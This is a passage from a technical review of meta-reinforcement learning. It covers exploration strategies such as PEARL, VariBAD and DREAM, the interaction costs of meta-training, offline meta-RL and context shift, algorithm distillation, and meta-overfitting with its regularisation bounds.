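In posterior sampling, the agent draws one task from its belief, acts for a whole episode as if that were the true task, updates the belief and draws again. This takes less computation than planning over beliefs because the agent only needs to know how to act in a known task, which is a much easier problem.

PEARL explores by sampling its latent context $z$. It draws the first $z$ from the prior and later ones from the encoder's output, and holds each $z$ fixed for an episode. If it drew a new $z$ at every step, the robot would keep changing direction and might never reach the arc.

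Suppose the eight goals are evenly spaced along the half-circle, from one end to the other, and the robot earns a reward only when it stands on the right one. Under posterior sampling, the robot walks from the centre to one untried goal per episode and waits there. It is equally likely to find the right one in any of the first eight episodes, so on average it needs

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+8}{8} = 4.5$$

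episodes. A robot that sweeps along the arc walks a distance of 1 to the first goal and then about 0.45 to each further one, or 4.1 in total. If an episode is long enough for this, the robot always finds the goal in the first episode.

The advantage shrinks as episodes get shorter. If the robot can cover a distance of only 2 per episode, it can check three goals before the reset and continue with the fourth in the next episode. It then needs 1.9 episodes on average. If it can cover a distance of only 1, it reaches one goal per episode, so sweeping is no better than guessing.

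Beck and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot chef looking for a stove along a curved counter. They say posterior sampling is inefficient because it uses the same policy to explore and exploit. A robot that knows where the stove is has no reason to sweep along the counter, so posterior sampling never produces a sweep, however accurate its belief about the stove's location.

### How trained agents explore

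Zintgraf and colleagues compared these strategies on their 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in a corner, loses 0.1 for each step it is not at the hidden goal and gains 1 for each step it is. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start. The upper limit is the performance of a policy given the goal's position. The Bayes-optimal policy matched this limit from the second episode on, while posterior sampling took six episodes. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, matched it from the third episode, having learned to search the remaining cells systematically.

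On simulated locomotion tasks, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did well only from the third. This is partly because the methods have different aims. Rakelly and colleagues measured PEARL's performance after two episodes of data collection, so they did not design it to score well in the first.

The PEARL experiment on exploration used the half-circle, with 100 random goals for training and another 100 for testing. At test time the robot received a reward only within a radius of 0.2 or 0.8 of the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average. This is close to the 4.5 of the eight-goal example, as one might expect, since a radius of 0.2 covers about an eighth of the arc. PEARL also reached a higher final return than MAESN, an earlier method that adapts its latent variables by gradient steps.

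Rakelly and colleagues then replaced PEARL's distribution over $z$ with a single value, and the agent could no longer solve the task. With an empty context, this version always starts from the same $z$. Only its individual actions are still random, which isn't enough to send the robot to a different part of the arc for a whole episode. This failure is specific to exploring by sampling. RL² also uses a single vector as its context, but updates it at every step, so its policy can learn to search.

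Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL with sparse rewards, but during meta-training they gave it a dense reward, which guides the robot even when it is far from the goal. They considered training on sparse rewards extremely difficult, because it would mean solving many sparse-reward tasks from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that PEARL can explore when rewards are sparse, but not that it can learn to do so from sparse rewards. Dense rewards are easy to provide in a simulator, where the designers know the goal.

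Beck and colleagues describe an alternative for tasks that differ only in their rewards. If the robot misses its goal but passes the goal location of another task, the training algorithm can relabel the episode as a success on that task.

Some transformers might also learn posterior sampling without being designed to. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is trained with supervised learning to predict a task's best action from a record of interactions with that task. If training were perfect, the probability it gives each action would equal the posterior probability that the action is best, so drawing an action from its output would be posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for transformers trained in practice, using three kinds of bandit problem.

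In the simplest of these problems, a correct belief depends only on how often the agent has pulled each arm and on each arm's total reward. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the action probabilities changed on average when they sorted the record by reward, or changed individual rewards while preserving the totals. The probabilities changed in every test. A second check used two variants of DPT that also predict rewards and can therefore generate imagined continuations of a record. A Bayesian agent's belief should not shift on average after data drawn from its own predictions, so its action probabilities after such continuations should average out to the current ones. Both variants failed this check in almost every setting.

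Yet one of these variants performed about as well as Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect small deviations, so a transformer could fail and still explore well. The failures therefore show that good performance is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning.

### Exploration pays only if the agent can use what it finds

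VariBAD and RL² learn to explore from return alone, which can go wrong early in training. On the two-armed machine, trying the second arm pays because the agent keeps pulling it if it turns out to be good. Suppose a half-trained agent always drops a bad arm, but after finding a good one it pulls it only with probability $q$ each time, and otherwise pulls the safe arm. Compared with always choosing the safe arm, trying the second arm changes the expected return by

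$$0.12\,q\,(T-1) - 0.3 .$$

With ten pulls, this is positive only if $q$ is above 0.28. Below that, training discourages the agent from trying the second arm. The agent then rarely finds a good arm, so it gets little practice returning to one, and $q$ stays low.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In its example, a robot chef gains nothing from finding ingredients until it can cook, and it cannot learn to cook until it has found them. A single policy trained to maximize return can represent the best strategy, but training may never reach it.

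Their method, DREAM, gives exploration and exploitation separate objectives. It requires a label $\mu$ for each training task, for which an arbitrary index number is enough. An encoder $F$ turns the label into a latent $z$, and an exploitation policy learns to solve the task given $z$, with no exploration needed. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\; z\sim F(z|\mu)}\big[V(z;\mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu),$$

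where $V$ is the exploitation policy's expected return, $I(z;\mu)$ measures how much $z$ reveals about the label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The encoder therefore keeps information such as the location of the ingredients, which raises the return, and discards the colour of the walls.

A separate exploration policy then learns to recover $z$ from experience. Let $f(\mu)$ be the encoding of the true task, and $g(\tau_{:t})$ a second network's estimate of it from the first $t$ steps of the exploration episode. The reward for the next step is the reduction in squared error, minus a small cost $c$ per step:

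$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \|f(\mu)-g(\tau_{:t})\|^2 - \|f(\mu)-g(\tau_{:t+1})\|^2 - c .$$

Suppose the true encoding is 2 and opening a fridge moves the estimate from 0 to 1.5. The reward is the drop in squared error minus a per-step penalty $c$, or $4 - 0.25 - c = 3.75 - c$. Looking at the wall leaves the estimate unchanged, so the reward is $-c$. The reward does not depend on how well the agent can cook, so the agent can learn to explore before it can cook well. A new task has no useful label to encode, so the exploitation policy receives the estimate instead.

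Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these objectives gives the same return as knowing the task if the networks are expressive enough, the exploration episode is long enough and no early action cuts off access to needed information. They also prove that, on a simple tabular problem, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

One test of DREAM used a grid with four coloured buses, each of which leads close to a different goal. The destinations change from task to task, and in one version a map reveals all of them. DREAM learned to visit the map in the exploration episode and then take the right bus. Posterior sampling cannot learn to visit the map, even with a perfect belief about the task, because it always acts as if it already knows the destinations, and an agent that knows them doesn't need the map. Two methods trained end to end,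 E-RL² and IMPORT, learned to walk to the goal without using the buses or the map.

In another version, grey buses led to places of no use. Without the information penalty, DREAM wasted its exploration on them.

A harder test used camera images. A sign behind a barrier named one of three colours, and the agent gained 1 point for collecting the object of that colour and lost 1 for collecting a wrong one. Guessing the colour loses a third of a point on average, so an agent that has not learned to read the sign scores higher by avoiding the objects. All the end-to-end methods ended up avoiding them, and only DREAM learned to read the sign.

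These results come from three training runs per method, on problems that Liu and colleagues designed to require exploration distinct from solving the task. They point out that standard locomotion benchmarks do not require this, since an agent can explore well by trying different ways of solving the task.

DREAM needs task labels, and because the labels are arbitrary, its encoder must see each training task often enough to learn what the label stands for. DREAM also assumes that the agent gets exploration episodes whose reward doesn't count. Beck and colleagues note that it may do badly when there are no such episodes or too few to find everything relevant. For example, a chef whose first meal counts should look for the spices while the water boils, but DREAM trains its exploration policy without regard to how that meal turns out.

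*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) also gives exploration its own objective. When data collection ends, the agent receives a reward equal to the probability of the most likely hypothesis. In the eight-goal example, an agent that has ruled out three goals would receive 0.2, and one that has found the goal would receive 1. This reward suits problems where the only aim is to identify the correct hypothesis. If the hypotheses also differed in irrelevant ways, the agent would have to work out those differences too.

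*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) addresses the case where reward from every episode counts toward the total, and its method needs no task labels. One policy learns to collect data that improves the next exploitation episode, and another learns to maximize reward in that episode. Norman and Clune combine the two only after training, by testing how many exploration episodes give the highest total reward.

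On bandits where one arm always gives a reward that is above average but not the highest, Norman and Clune's method collected a total reward of 127.7, against 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In a maze, it scored 0.47, while RL² and VariBAD scored 0 and HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus during training, scored 0.07. When Norman and Clune changed two of their three domains so that exploring no longer reduced reward, the competing methods improved significantly. This supports their explanation that those agents had learned from early losses not to explore.

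One drawback is that the number of exploration episodes is the same for every task, so an agent that finds the best option in its first episode still has to complete the rest. The exploration policy also doesn't take its own returns into account, so nothing discourages it from making serious mistakes.

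## How much interaction does meta-training use, and what reduces it?

An agent learns to explore new tasks well by practising on many others, and every step of that practice adds to the interaction that meta-training uses. The number of steps can vary greatly between algorithms, even on the same tasks. On the half-circle, MAESN used about a hundred times as many steps as PEARL. Much of that gap depends on whether the algorithm can learn from the same transition more than once.

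### Why fresh data is expensive

RL², MAML and most other early methods are on-policy. They improve the policy with a gradient of the form

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big],$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in episode $\tau$. The gradient makes actions from high-return episodes more likely. But the average runs over episodes that the current policy would produce, so after an update the old episodes come from the wrong policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm of this kind, makes a few updates with each batch and then discards it. In meta-training a batch also has to cover many tasks. With 40 tasks and two 200-step episodes on each, one batch takes 16,000 steps, and 100 million steps provide only 6,250 batches.

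An off-policy algorithm stores its transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. The critic's target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Both depend on the state, the action and the task, regardless of which policy chose the action, so a transition collected at the start of training is still an accurate record of the task at the end.

The encoder is harder to train this way because its input at test time is whatever the agent has just collected, which may differ from the data in the buffer. An exact Bayesian update would work on data from any source, since the belief does not depend on the policy that produced the transitions. A trained network only approximates that update, and does so reliably only for contexts like the ones it trained on. Much of a half-circle buffer, for example, may consist of early episodes in which the robot shuffled about near the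 centre. When the robot walks directly to a wrong goal at test time and finds nothing, the encoder must interpret a kind of context it rarely trained on.

Rakelly and colleagues point out a second obstacle. An exploration strategy has to control which states the agent visits, but value-based algorithms minimise a prediction error and have no direct control over this. The researchers could not get a straightforward combination of meta-learning and a value-based algorithm to train.

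### PEARL's two batches

PEARL gets round both obstacles by training the encoder and the policy on different data. Exploration comes from sampling $z$, so the off-policy algorithm only has to learn how to act once $z$ is given. Each training task has its own replay buffer, and meta-training repeats these steps:

1. For each task, the agent starts with an empty context, collects data by sampling $z$ as it would on a new task, and stores the transitions.
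2. The algorithm then draws two batches per task. The context batch comes only from recently collected data, which the agent replaces every 1,000 training steps. The other batch comes from the task's entire buffer.
3. The encoder turns the context batch into a distribution, and the algorithm draws $z$ from it. It attaches this $z$ to every transition in the other batch, as if it were part of the state.
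4. The actor (the policy network) and the critic learn from those transitions. The critic's error also trains the encoder, together with the KL penalty.

The encoder trains on contexts similar to those at test time, while the actor and critic train on all the data the agent has collected. They are trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an efficient off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions.

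In 2019 Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six locomotion problems in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Three had 100 training and 30 test tasks: a two-legged "half-cheetah" had to match a target speed, a humanoid had to run in a given direction, and a four-legged "ant" had to reach a goal. A fourth varied the physical parameters of a walking robot, with 40 training and 10 test tasks. In the other two, the cheetah and the ant each had to run forwards or backwards. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the score was the return after two episodes of adaptation.

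PEARL was compared with RL², MAML and ProMP (another policy-gradient method), which all ran for 100 million steps. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer steps, which implies roughly one to five million. Its final return was 50 to 100% higher on five of the six problems.

These averages come from three random seeds, and the two forwards-or-backwards problems have only two tasks each, so their results are weak evidence of performance on new tasks. RL² did much better than in earlier publications, which Rakelly and colleagues attribute to PPO and possibly better settings. Such efficiency ratios therefore depend on how well the competing methods were tuned, though tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

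The ablations support the mismatched-data explanation. Performance fell significantly when the context batch came from the whole buffer. Using one old batch as both context and training data worked better than using two separate old batches, perhaps because the overlap made learning easier. PEARL's own sampling still worked best.

Training the policy on whole trajectories also hurt performance. Neighbouring steps in a trajectory are very similar, so a batch of them contains less independent information than a shuffled batch of the same size. Rakelly and colleagues also tried a fully recurrent off-policy agent with no separate encoder, but got no reasonable results.

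### Later agents

Later methods avoided that failure. Meta-Q-Learning, published soon afterwards, combines a simple recurrent summary of the context with off-policy learning. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) reports that Meta-Q-Learning outperformed both PEARL and RL². AMAGO also learns off-policy, but uses a transformer whose input spans several episodes, so an agent can have a long memory and still learn from stored data.

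Model-based agents also save real steps by learning a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then planning with it or training on imagined trials. MAMBA, which uses the half-circle as one of its benchmarks, is model-based. Each real step can support many imagined ones, though this takes more computation. The saving depends on the model's accuracy, since a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

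On-policy training has improved too. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECET, a transformer trained with PPO. Its first level summarises each episode, and its second combines the summaries into a description of the task. With 10 episodes of 20 sampled steps each, an ordinary transformer would compare all 200 steps with each other, or 40,000 pairs. ECET's two levels compare at most $10 \times 20^2 + 10^2 = 4{,}100$ pairs. This saves computation rather than interaction, but it also lets the agent use more of its earlier episodes.

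Shala and colleagues ran five seeds and gave every method the same number of steps: 10 million on MuJoCo, 50 million on Meta-World and 25 million on ManiSkill, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks with camera images. ECET's success rate was above 80% on the training tasks of Meta-World's ML10 and above 60% on those of ML45, roughly 20% ahead of RL², PEARL, VariBAD, TrMRL and AMAGO. On the held-out tasks, its success rate was only about 35% for ML10 and 40% for ML45.

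An on-policy agent beat two off-policy agents with the same number of steps, at least on problems with many different kinds of task. The number of steps an agent needs evidently depends on more than data reuse. On the MuJoCo problems, the on-policy methods VariBAD and TrMRL also adapted well after 10 million steps, a tenth of the steps PEARL's competitors used in 2019. PEARL's factor of 20 to 100 is therefore best read as a comparison with the on-policy methods of its time.

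### When does meta-training pay off?

The break-even point is the cost of meta-training divided by the saving on each new task. If meta-training takes $C$ steps, learning one task from scratch takes $s$ and adapting to it takes $a$, the number of new tasks needed is

$$n = \frac{C}{s-a}.$$

If $C$ is 100 million steps, $s$ is 1 million and $a$ is 400 (two episodes of 200 steps), meta-training saves steps overall after about 100 tasks. If $C$ is 5 million, it does so after about 5. AdA, a very large meta-RL agent from DeepMind, used 100 billion steps, for which the same formula gives about 100,000 tasks.

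The number of adaptation steps hardly changes the result. If adapting took 40,000 steps instead of 400, the first figure would rise only from 100 to 104. The number of steps needed to learn from scratch matters far more. Beaussant and Mounsif trained ordinary SAC agents on the cheetah's target speeds with 400,000 steps each. With that value for $s$, a meta-training run of 100 million steps reduces total interaction only after 250 tasks. Better single-task algorithms therefore make meta-training harder to justify, unless it also benefits from them, as PEARL did from SAC.

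The formula also assumes that adaptation always works. Suppose it succeeds on a fraction $p$ of new tasks, and the agent has to learn the rest from scratch. The average saving per task is then $ps - a$ instead of $s - a$. With $p$ = 0.5, the break-even point in the first example doubles to about 200 tasks. If the adapted agent succeeds but performs worse than one trained from scratch, the formula compares the interaction needed to reach two different levels of performance.

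### Learning from recordings

If suitable recordings of many tasks already exist, $C$ can fall to zero. Offline meta-RL starts with a fixed dataset for each training task, collected by another policy, usually called the behaviour policy. The agent doesn't interact with any environment until it is given a new task.

Offline learning has a well-known difficulty even with a single task. The critic can overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't contain, and no new experience will correct it. Methods therefore keep the policy close to the data. One of them, TD3+BC, maximises

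$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\lambda$ sets the balance between a high estimated value and staying close to the recording.

A context encoder adds a second difficulty, context shift. The probability of a recorded context is

$$p(c \mid \mathcal{M}) = p(s_1)\prod_{j} \pi_\beta(a_j|s_j)\; P(s_{j+1}, r_j \mid s_j, a_j, \mathcal{M}),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy for that task. At test time the agent collects the context with a policy of its own, so only the factor $\pi_\beta$ changes. That can be enough to mislead the encoder. If each half-circle dataset shows an expert walking to its goal, the encoder can infer the goal from the direction of the walk and ignore the rewards. A robot that tries 90 degrees on a new task will then produce a context that suggests a goal at 90 degrees, even if it found nothing there. PEARL's answer,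 fresh data for the encoder, isn't available offline.

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage. They used 20 training tasks per environment and tested each method twice on new tasks from the same range, once with a context recorded by the behaviour policy and once with a context the agent had collected itself. A score of 0 corresponds to a random agent and 100 to an expert. These are the averages over five seeds for three of their eight environments:

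| Method | Ant-Goal, recorded | Ant-Goal, own | Ant-Dir, recorded | Ant-Dir, own | Hopper-Mass, recorded | Hopper-Mass, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 99.0 | 49.1 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| FOCAL | 93.9 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 42.4 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| CSRO | 94.6 | 80.9 | 65.2 | 54.6 | 83.7 | 88.9 |
| UNICORN | 95.5 | 79.0 | 62.3 | 41.3 | 85.8 | 84.4 |
| ER-TRL | 107.7 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

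On Ant-Goal, where the robot must find a goal position, offline PEARL loses half its score when it has to collect its own context. A test with recorded contexts would have made the agent look nearly perfect, but it assumes that somebody has already trained an expert on the new task, which meta-training is meant to make unnecessary. On Hopper-Mass, where a one-legged robot of unknown mass must move as fast as it can, there is no consistent drop. Experts for different masses probably behave much alike, so their behaviour reveals little about the task.

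FOCAL uses a contrastive kind of loss. UNICORN adds a decoder that predicts rewards and next states. CSRO and ER-TRL, the method of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues, try to remove information about the behaviour policy from $z$. That information equals

$$I(z;\pi_\beta) = H(\pi_\beta) - H(\pi_\beta \mid z),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. The encoder can't change the first term, so it has to raise the second. To estimate it, ER-TRL trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and $z$. The encoder then learns to make the generator's actions as varied as possible.

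Used alone, this objective would remove too much information. On the half-circle, the goal determines which way an expert walks, so removing all information about the walk would also remove the goal. ER-TRL therefore keeps a FOCAL-style loss that separates tasks, and the result depends on the balance between the two objectives. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues expected their objective to help most where experts differ most between tasks. On tasks from the training range, the correlation between the benefit and the difference among experts was 0.75, but with so few environments it fell just short of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.058).

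Another remedy changes the training contexts. GENTLE, introduced in *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023), first trains a model of each task's rewards and dynamics. It then takes states from all the datasets, uses the current policy to choose an action in each, and uses the task's model to fill in the reward and next state. The contexts for different tasks now cover similar states and come from the same policy that will explore at test time, so the encoder has to rely on rewards and dynamics. On new running directions for the ant, GENTLE's return was about 502, against 88 for BOReL and 21 for CORRO, two earlier methods with the same aim. FOCAL came much closer on the training directions, with 490 against GENTLE's 570. The main risk is that a task's model can be wrong about states missing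 from that task's dataset, so Zhou and colleagues draw a larger share of states from the task's own data than their theory recommends.

In 2026, He, Zheng and colleagues proposed CTMRL in *Improving Generalization in Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Cross-task Contexts*. The method groups similar tasks by assigning each task's latent context to the nearest of a small set of shared vectors. It trains these vectors to predict rewards and next states for every task in the group, and a contrastive loss then separates the tasks within each group. The number of groups affected performance. When the tasks were different target speeds for the cheetah, the average return on new tasks was −151 with 2 groups, −108 with 16 and −131 with 64.

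He and colleagues compared eight methods in seven environments, using six random seeds and the same recorded data for every method. On new Ant-Goal tasks, CTMRL's return was −379, and the next best was −417 from IDAQ, a 2023 method that discards test-time data that look too unfamiliar. CTMRL did no better than IDAQ on a simple point robot (−4.81 against −4.76), and its advantage on the cheetah was within the margin of error.

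The same comparison casts doubt on the earlier rankings. ER-TRL, which was clearly the best method on Ant-Goal in its own paper, came second from last on that task in this comparison, with −616, and GENTLE came last on the point robot. As He and colleagues acknowledge, using the same recordings for every method may produce results that differ from the published ones. A remedy for context shift can apparently work well on one set of recordings and poorly on another, so someone with new data can't just pick the latest method from a table.

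### Imitating a learner

Most offline methods learn from recordings of agents acting. Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses recordings of agents learning. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of $N$ tasks, and the dataset preserves its whole history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. A sequence model then learns to predict each action from everything that came before:

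$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, s_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of task $n$ up to step $t-1$, including earlier episodes.

In the half-circle task, a learning history for a goal at 70 degrees begins with aimless wandering and ends with straight walks to the goal. To predict the actions in the middle, the model has to infer from the earlier episodes where rewards occurred and how much the learner had improved. On a new task, the model starts with an empty history and behaves like a beginner. As its own episodes fill the context, it predicts what a learner would do next, which is usually a little better than before. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Because the training data include beginners' behaviour, the training contexts also resemble what an agent would collect on an unfamiliar task.

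The histories are very long, so training usually keeps only some of the episodes. Skipping episodes also speeds up the learning that the model imitates, but skipping too many makes adaptation unstable. Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the usual transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose computation grows linearly with sequence length, whereas the computation for attention grows quadratically. For the cheetah's target speeds, they kept one episode in eight of a 400,000-step history, or about 50,000 steps. Only the model whose context covered all of these steps learned to adapt, while models with shorter contexts stopped improving early.

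With three seeds and ten new tasks per seed, the Mamba version beat both the transformer and MACAW, an offline method related to MAML, in all four environments. It beat Meta-Q-Learning in two, although Meta-Q-Learning could interact with the training tasks. MACAW had far fewer training tasks than in its original tests (only 15 target speeds, for example), which Beaussant and Mounsif say explains its weak results.

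Recording thousands of episodes of learning on every task is laborious, and real learning curves are often erratic. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, therefore manufacture the histories. They take a trained demonstrator $\pi_D$ and mix its actions with random ones $u$:

$$a = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_D(s) + \epsilon\, u .$$

As $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0, the recorded behaviour goes from random to expert and looks like a smooth learning curve. The resulting model, Vintix, has 300 million weights and was trained on 87 tasks from four domains, including robot arms, two-handed manipulation and industrial control. On the training tasks, it started poorly and improved over successive episodes to nearly the demonstrators' level. It also handled moderate changes in gravity and viscosity. It mostly failed on entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking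 a door, but did no better than chance at picking an object from a bin.

Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), replaces algorithm distillation with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The context is now a shuffled set of noisy transitions, and the model predicts what the demonstrator would do in a given state. Vintix II has 928 million weights and trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, with 46 more held out for testing. Given 2,500 transitions of expert demonstration on a new task, it reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score in four domains, including driving and heating control. With no demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but fell behind on Meta-World and two-handed manipulation.

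Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploitation but still limited at exploration. Manufactured histories may be part of the reason. On the half-circle, a noisy expert drifts towards a goal it can already reach, so none of its episodes includes a sweep along the arc for the model to imitate.

Both approaches also depend on the quality of the recorded behaviour. Algorithm distillation can inherit the source algorithm's flaws, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer must be given the best action in each state, which is often unknown. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding value estimates to the transformer. Its method, S-ICQL, estimates a state's value using a squared error that penalises low estimates more heavily than high ones. Suppose the recordings contain two actions from a state, worth 2 and 10. An ordinary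 average gives 6. If the error for being too low counts nine times as much, the estimate is 9.2, which is close to the value of the better action and doesn't require estimating the value of an action nobody tried. The policy then imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that beat the estimate. It can combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another, even if no recorded episode was good throughout. In tests on discrete and continuous tasks, the gains were largest when the recordings were poor.

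### What the recordings cost

Somebody has to produce the recordings, and they are often more expensive than online meta-training would have been:

| Source | Training tasks | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues | 20 per environment | 3.6 million per environment |
| Beaussant and Mounsif | 15 to 70 per environment | 6 to 17.5 million per environment |
| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix | 87 | 222.7 million |
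| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix II | 209 | 709.7 million |

Algorithm distillation learns from recorded reinforcement learning runs, so most of its interaction happens while those runs are recorded. Beaussant and Mounsif used 100,000 to 500,000 steps on each task. Their cheetah data took 6 million steps for 15 target speeds. PEARL collects its data online, and its reported saving implies that it used at most about 5 million steps for 100 speeds.

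The figures in the other rows exclude the training of the agents that made the recordings. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues first trained a SAC agent to expert level on every task. For Vintix, Polubarov and colleagues reused some existing demonstrators but had to train others, including all those for two-handed manipulation.

If a factory or a power company already has logs of many related tasks, $C$ is close to zero. However, such logs tend to show competent operators doing their usual job, with few mistakes and little exploration. GENTLE was designed for this kind of narrow data. If the recordings have to be made specially, the steps used to make them belong in the break-even formula. With $s$ = 1 million and 2,500 steps of demonstration on each new task, Vintix II's recordings alone would take about 710 new tasks to break even.

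## Why should good adaptation require many different training tasks?

Replay buffers, world models and recorded data all let an agent learn more from each environment step, but none of them adds a training task. For example, a robot trained on 20 goals along a half-circle is still tested on goals elsewhere on the half-circle.

### Each task is one data point

The outer loop is supposed to maximise expected return over the whole task distribution, but it can only measure the average over its $n$ training tasks. Take a fixed policy and test it for $m$ trials on each of them. The variance of its average return is

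$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2$ the variance between trials on the same task. Suppose these are 1 and 4. Ten tasks with 1,000 trials each give a variance of 0.1004. A thousand tasks with 10 trials each use just as many trials and give 0.0014. Further trials on the same ten tasks can never bring the variance below 0.1.

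Training makes the problem worse because the outer loop searches for the policy that does best on these $n$ tasks, rather than scoring a fixed policy. It therefore also selects for behaviour that works only because of the tasks' peculiarities.

The idea of treating tasks as data points is older than deep meta-RL. *Learning Internal Representations* (1995), a theoretical paper on supervised learning, sets separate requirements for the number of tasks and the number of examples in each. The required number of tasks is very large, but once a learner has met it, it needs fewer examples on a new task. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) make the same separation in meta-RL in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*. Their learner can interact indefinitely with simulators of $n$ tasks, so only $n$ limits what it can learn.

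### Meta-overfitting

Suppose a robot chef trains in 20 kitchens, each with walls of a different colour. It can learn to recognise the kitchen from its first camera image and go straight to the right cupboard. It would earn a high return in training without ever learning to look inside cupboards to find things, so in a new kitchen it wouldn't know how to find anything. This is called meta-overfitting, where the agent learns to recognise its training tasks instead of learning how to find out about a new one.

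*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes the same failure in supervised meta-learning, using an example in which each patient is a task. A model can prescribe accurately for the patients it trained on and still fail to adapt to new ones. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this failure can occur even when the model does well on new data from its training tasks. Testing the chef on new episodes in its 20 kitchens could therefore miss the failure, so its makers have to test it in kitchens it hasn't trained in.

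One remedy is to design the tasks so that no single policy can solve them all without using the context. The half-circle tasks already have this property, since every goal looks the same from the centre. But an agent can still memorise the training goals and search only those, as the robot did when it trained on two goals and walked past a third.

*Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "meta-overfitting" in a second sense, to mean the mismatch between stored and freshly collected contexts. This mismatch is a problem of data collection and can arise with any number of tasks.

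### Regularising the policy

Two theoretical analyses give upper bounds on regret, defined here as the difference in expected performance between the learned policy and the Bayes-optimal one. Both are stated in terms of costs rather than rewards, with a cost between 0 and $C_{\max}$ per step and $T$ steps in the whole trial.

Tamar and colleagues start with a policy that does as well as possible on the training tasks. A policy with memory can respond differently to every history, and there are roughly $(|S||A||C|)^T$ histories of $T$ steps for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $|C|$ cost levels. With 10 states, 2 actions and 2 cost levels, there are roughly $40^5$, or about 100 million, histories of five steps. The simplest bound requires a number of training tasks proportional to the number of histories.

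Good adaptation can require exponentially many training tasks. In an example by Tamar and colleagues, each task has its own code of $T$ binary digits, and the agent's path usually spells out the code. Only the last action affects the cost, and the right choice depends on the task. If the $2^T$ tasks are equally likely, a training set of $2^T$ random draws misses about 37% of them, or about 377 of 1,024 tasks when $T = 10$. On a task missing from the training set, the agent can read the code but has no training data on which action goes with it.

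The example depends on the agent having only one episode in each task. Tamar and colleagues point out that with several episodes, an agent trained on any set of tasks could try one action in the first episode, observe the cost and choose correctly from then on. So a general way of exploring can replace some knowledge of particular tasks.

Their remedy is to add a penalty $\lambda\|\pi(\cdot|h)\|_2$ for each history $h$ the agent meets. This norm is smallest when all actions are equally likely, so the penalty discourages the policy from committing itself on the evidence of a few tasks. They prove that leaving out one training task then changes the policy's expected cost on any task by at most $\kappa/(\lambda n)$. A policy that depends so little on any single training task should do about as well on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

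$$\text{regret} \le 2\lambda T + \frac{2\kappa}{\lambda n} + \Big(\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda} + 3C_{\max}T\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \kappa = 2D^2C_{\max}^2T^2|A| .$$

The first term is the price of the penalty. The others shrink with more tasks, but grow if $\lambda$ is too small.

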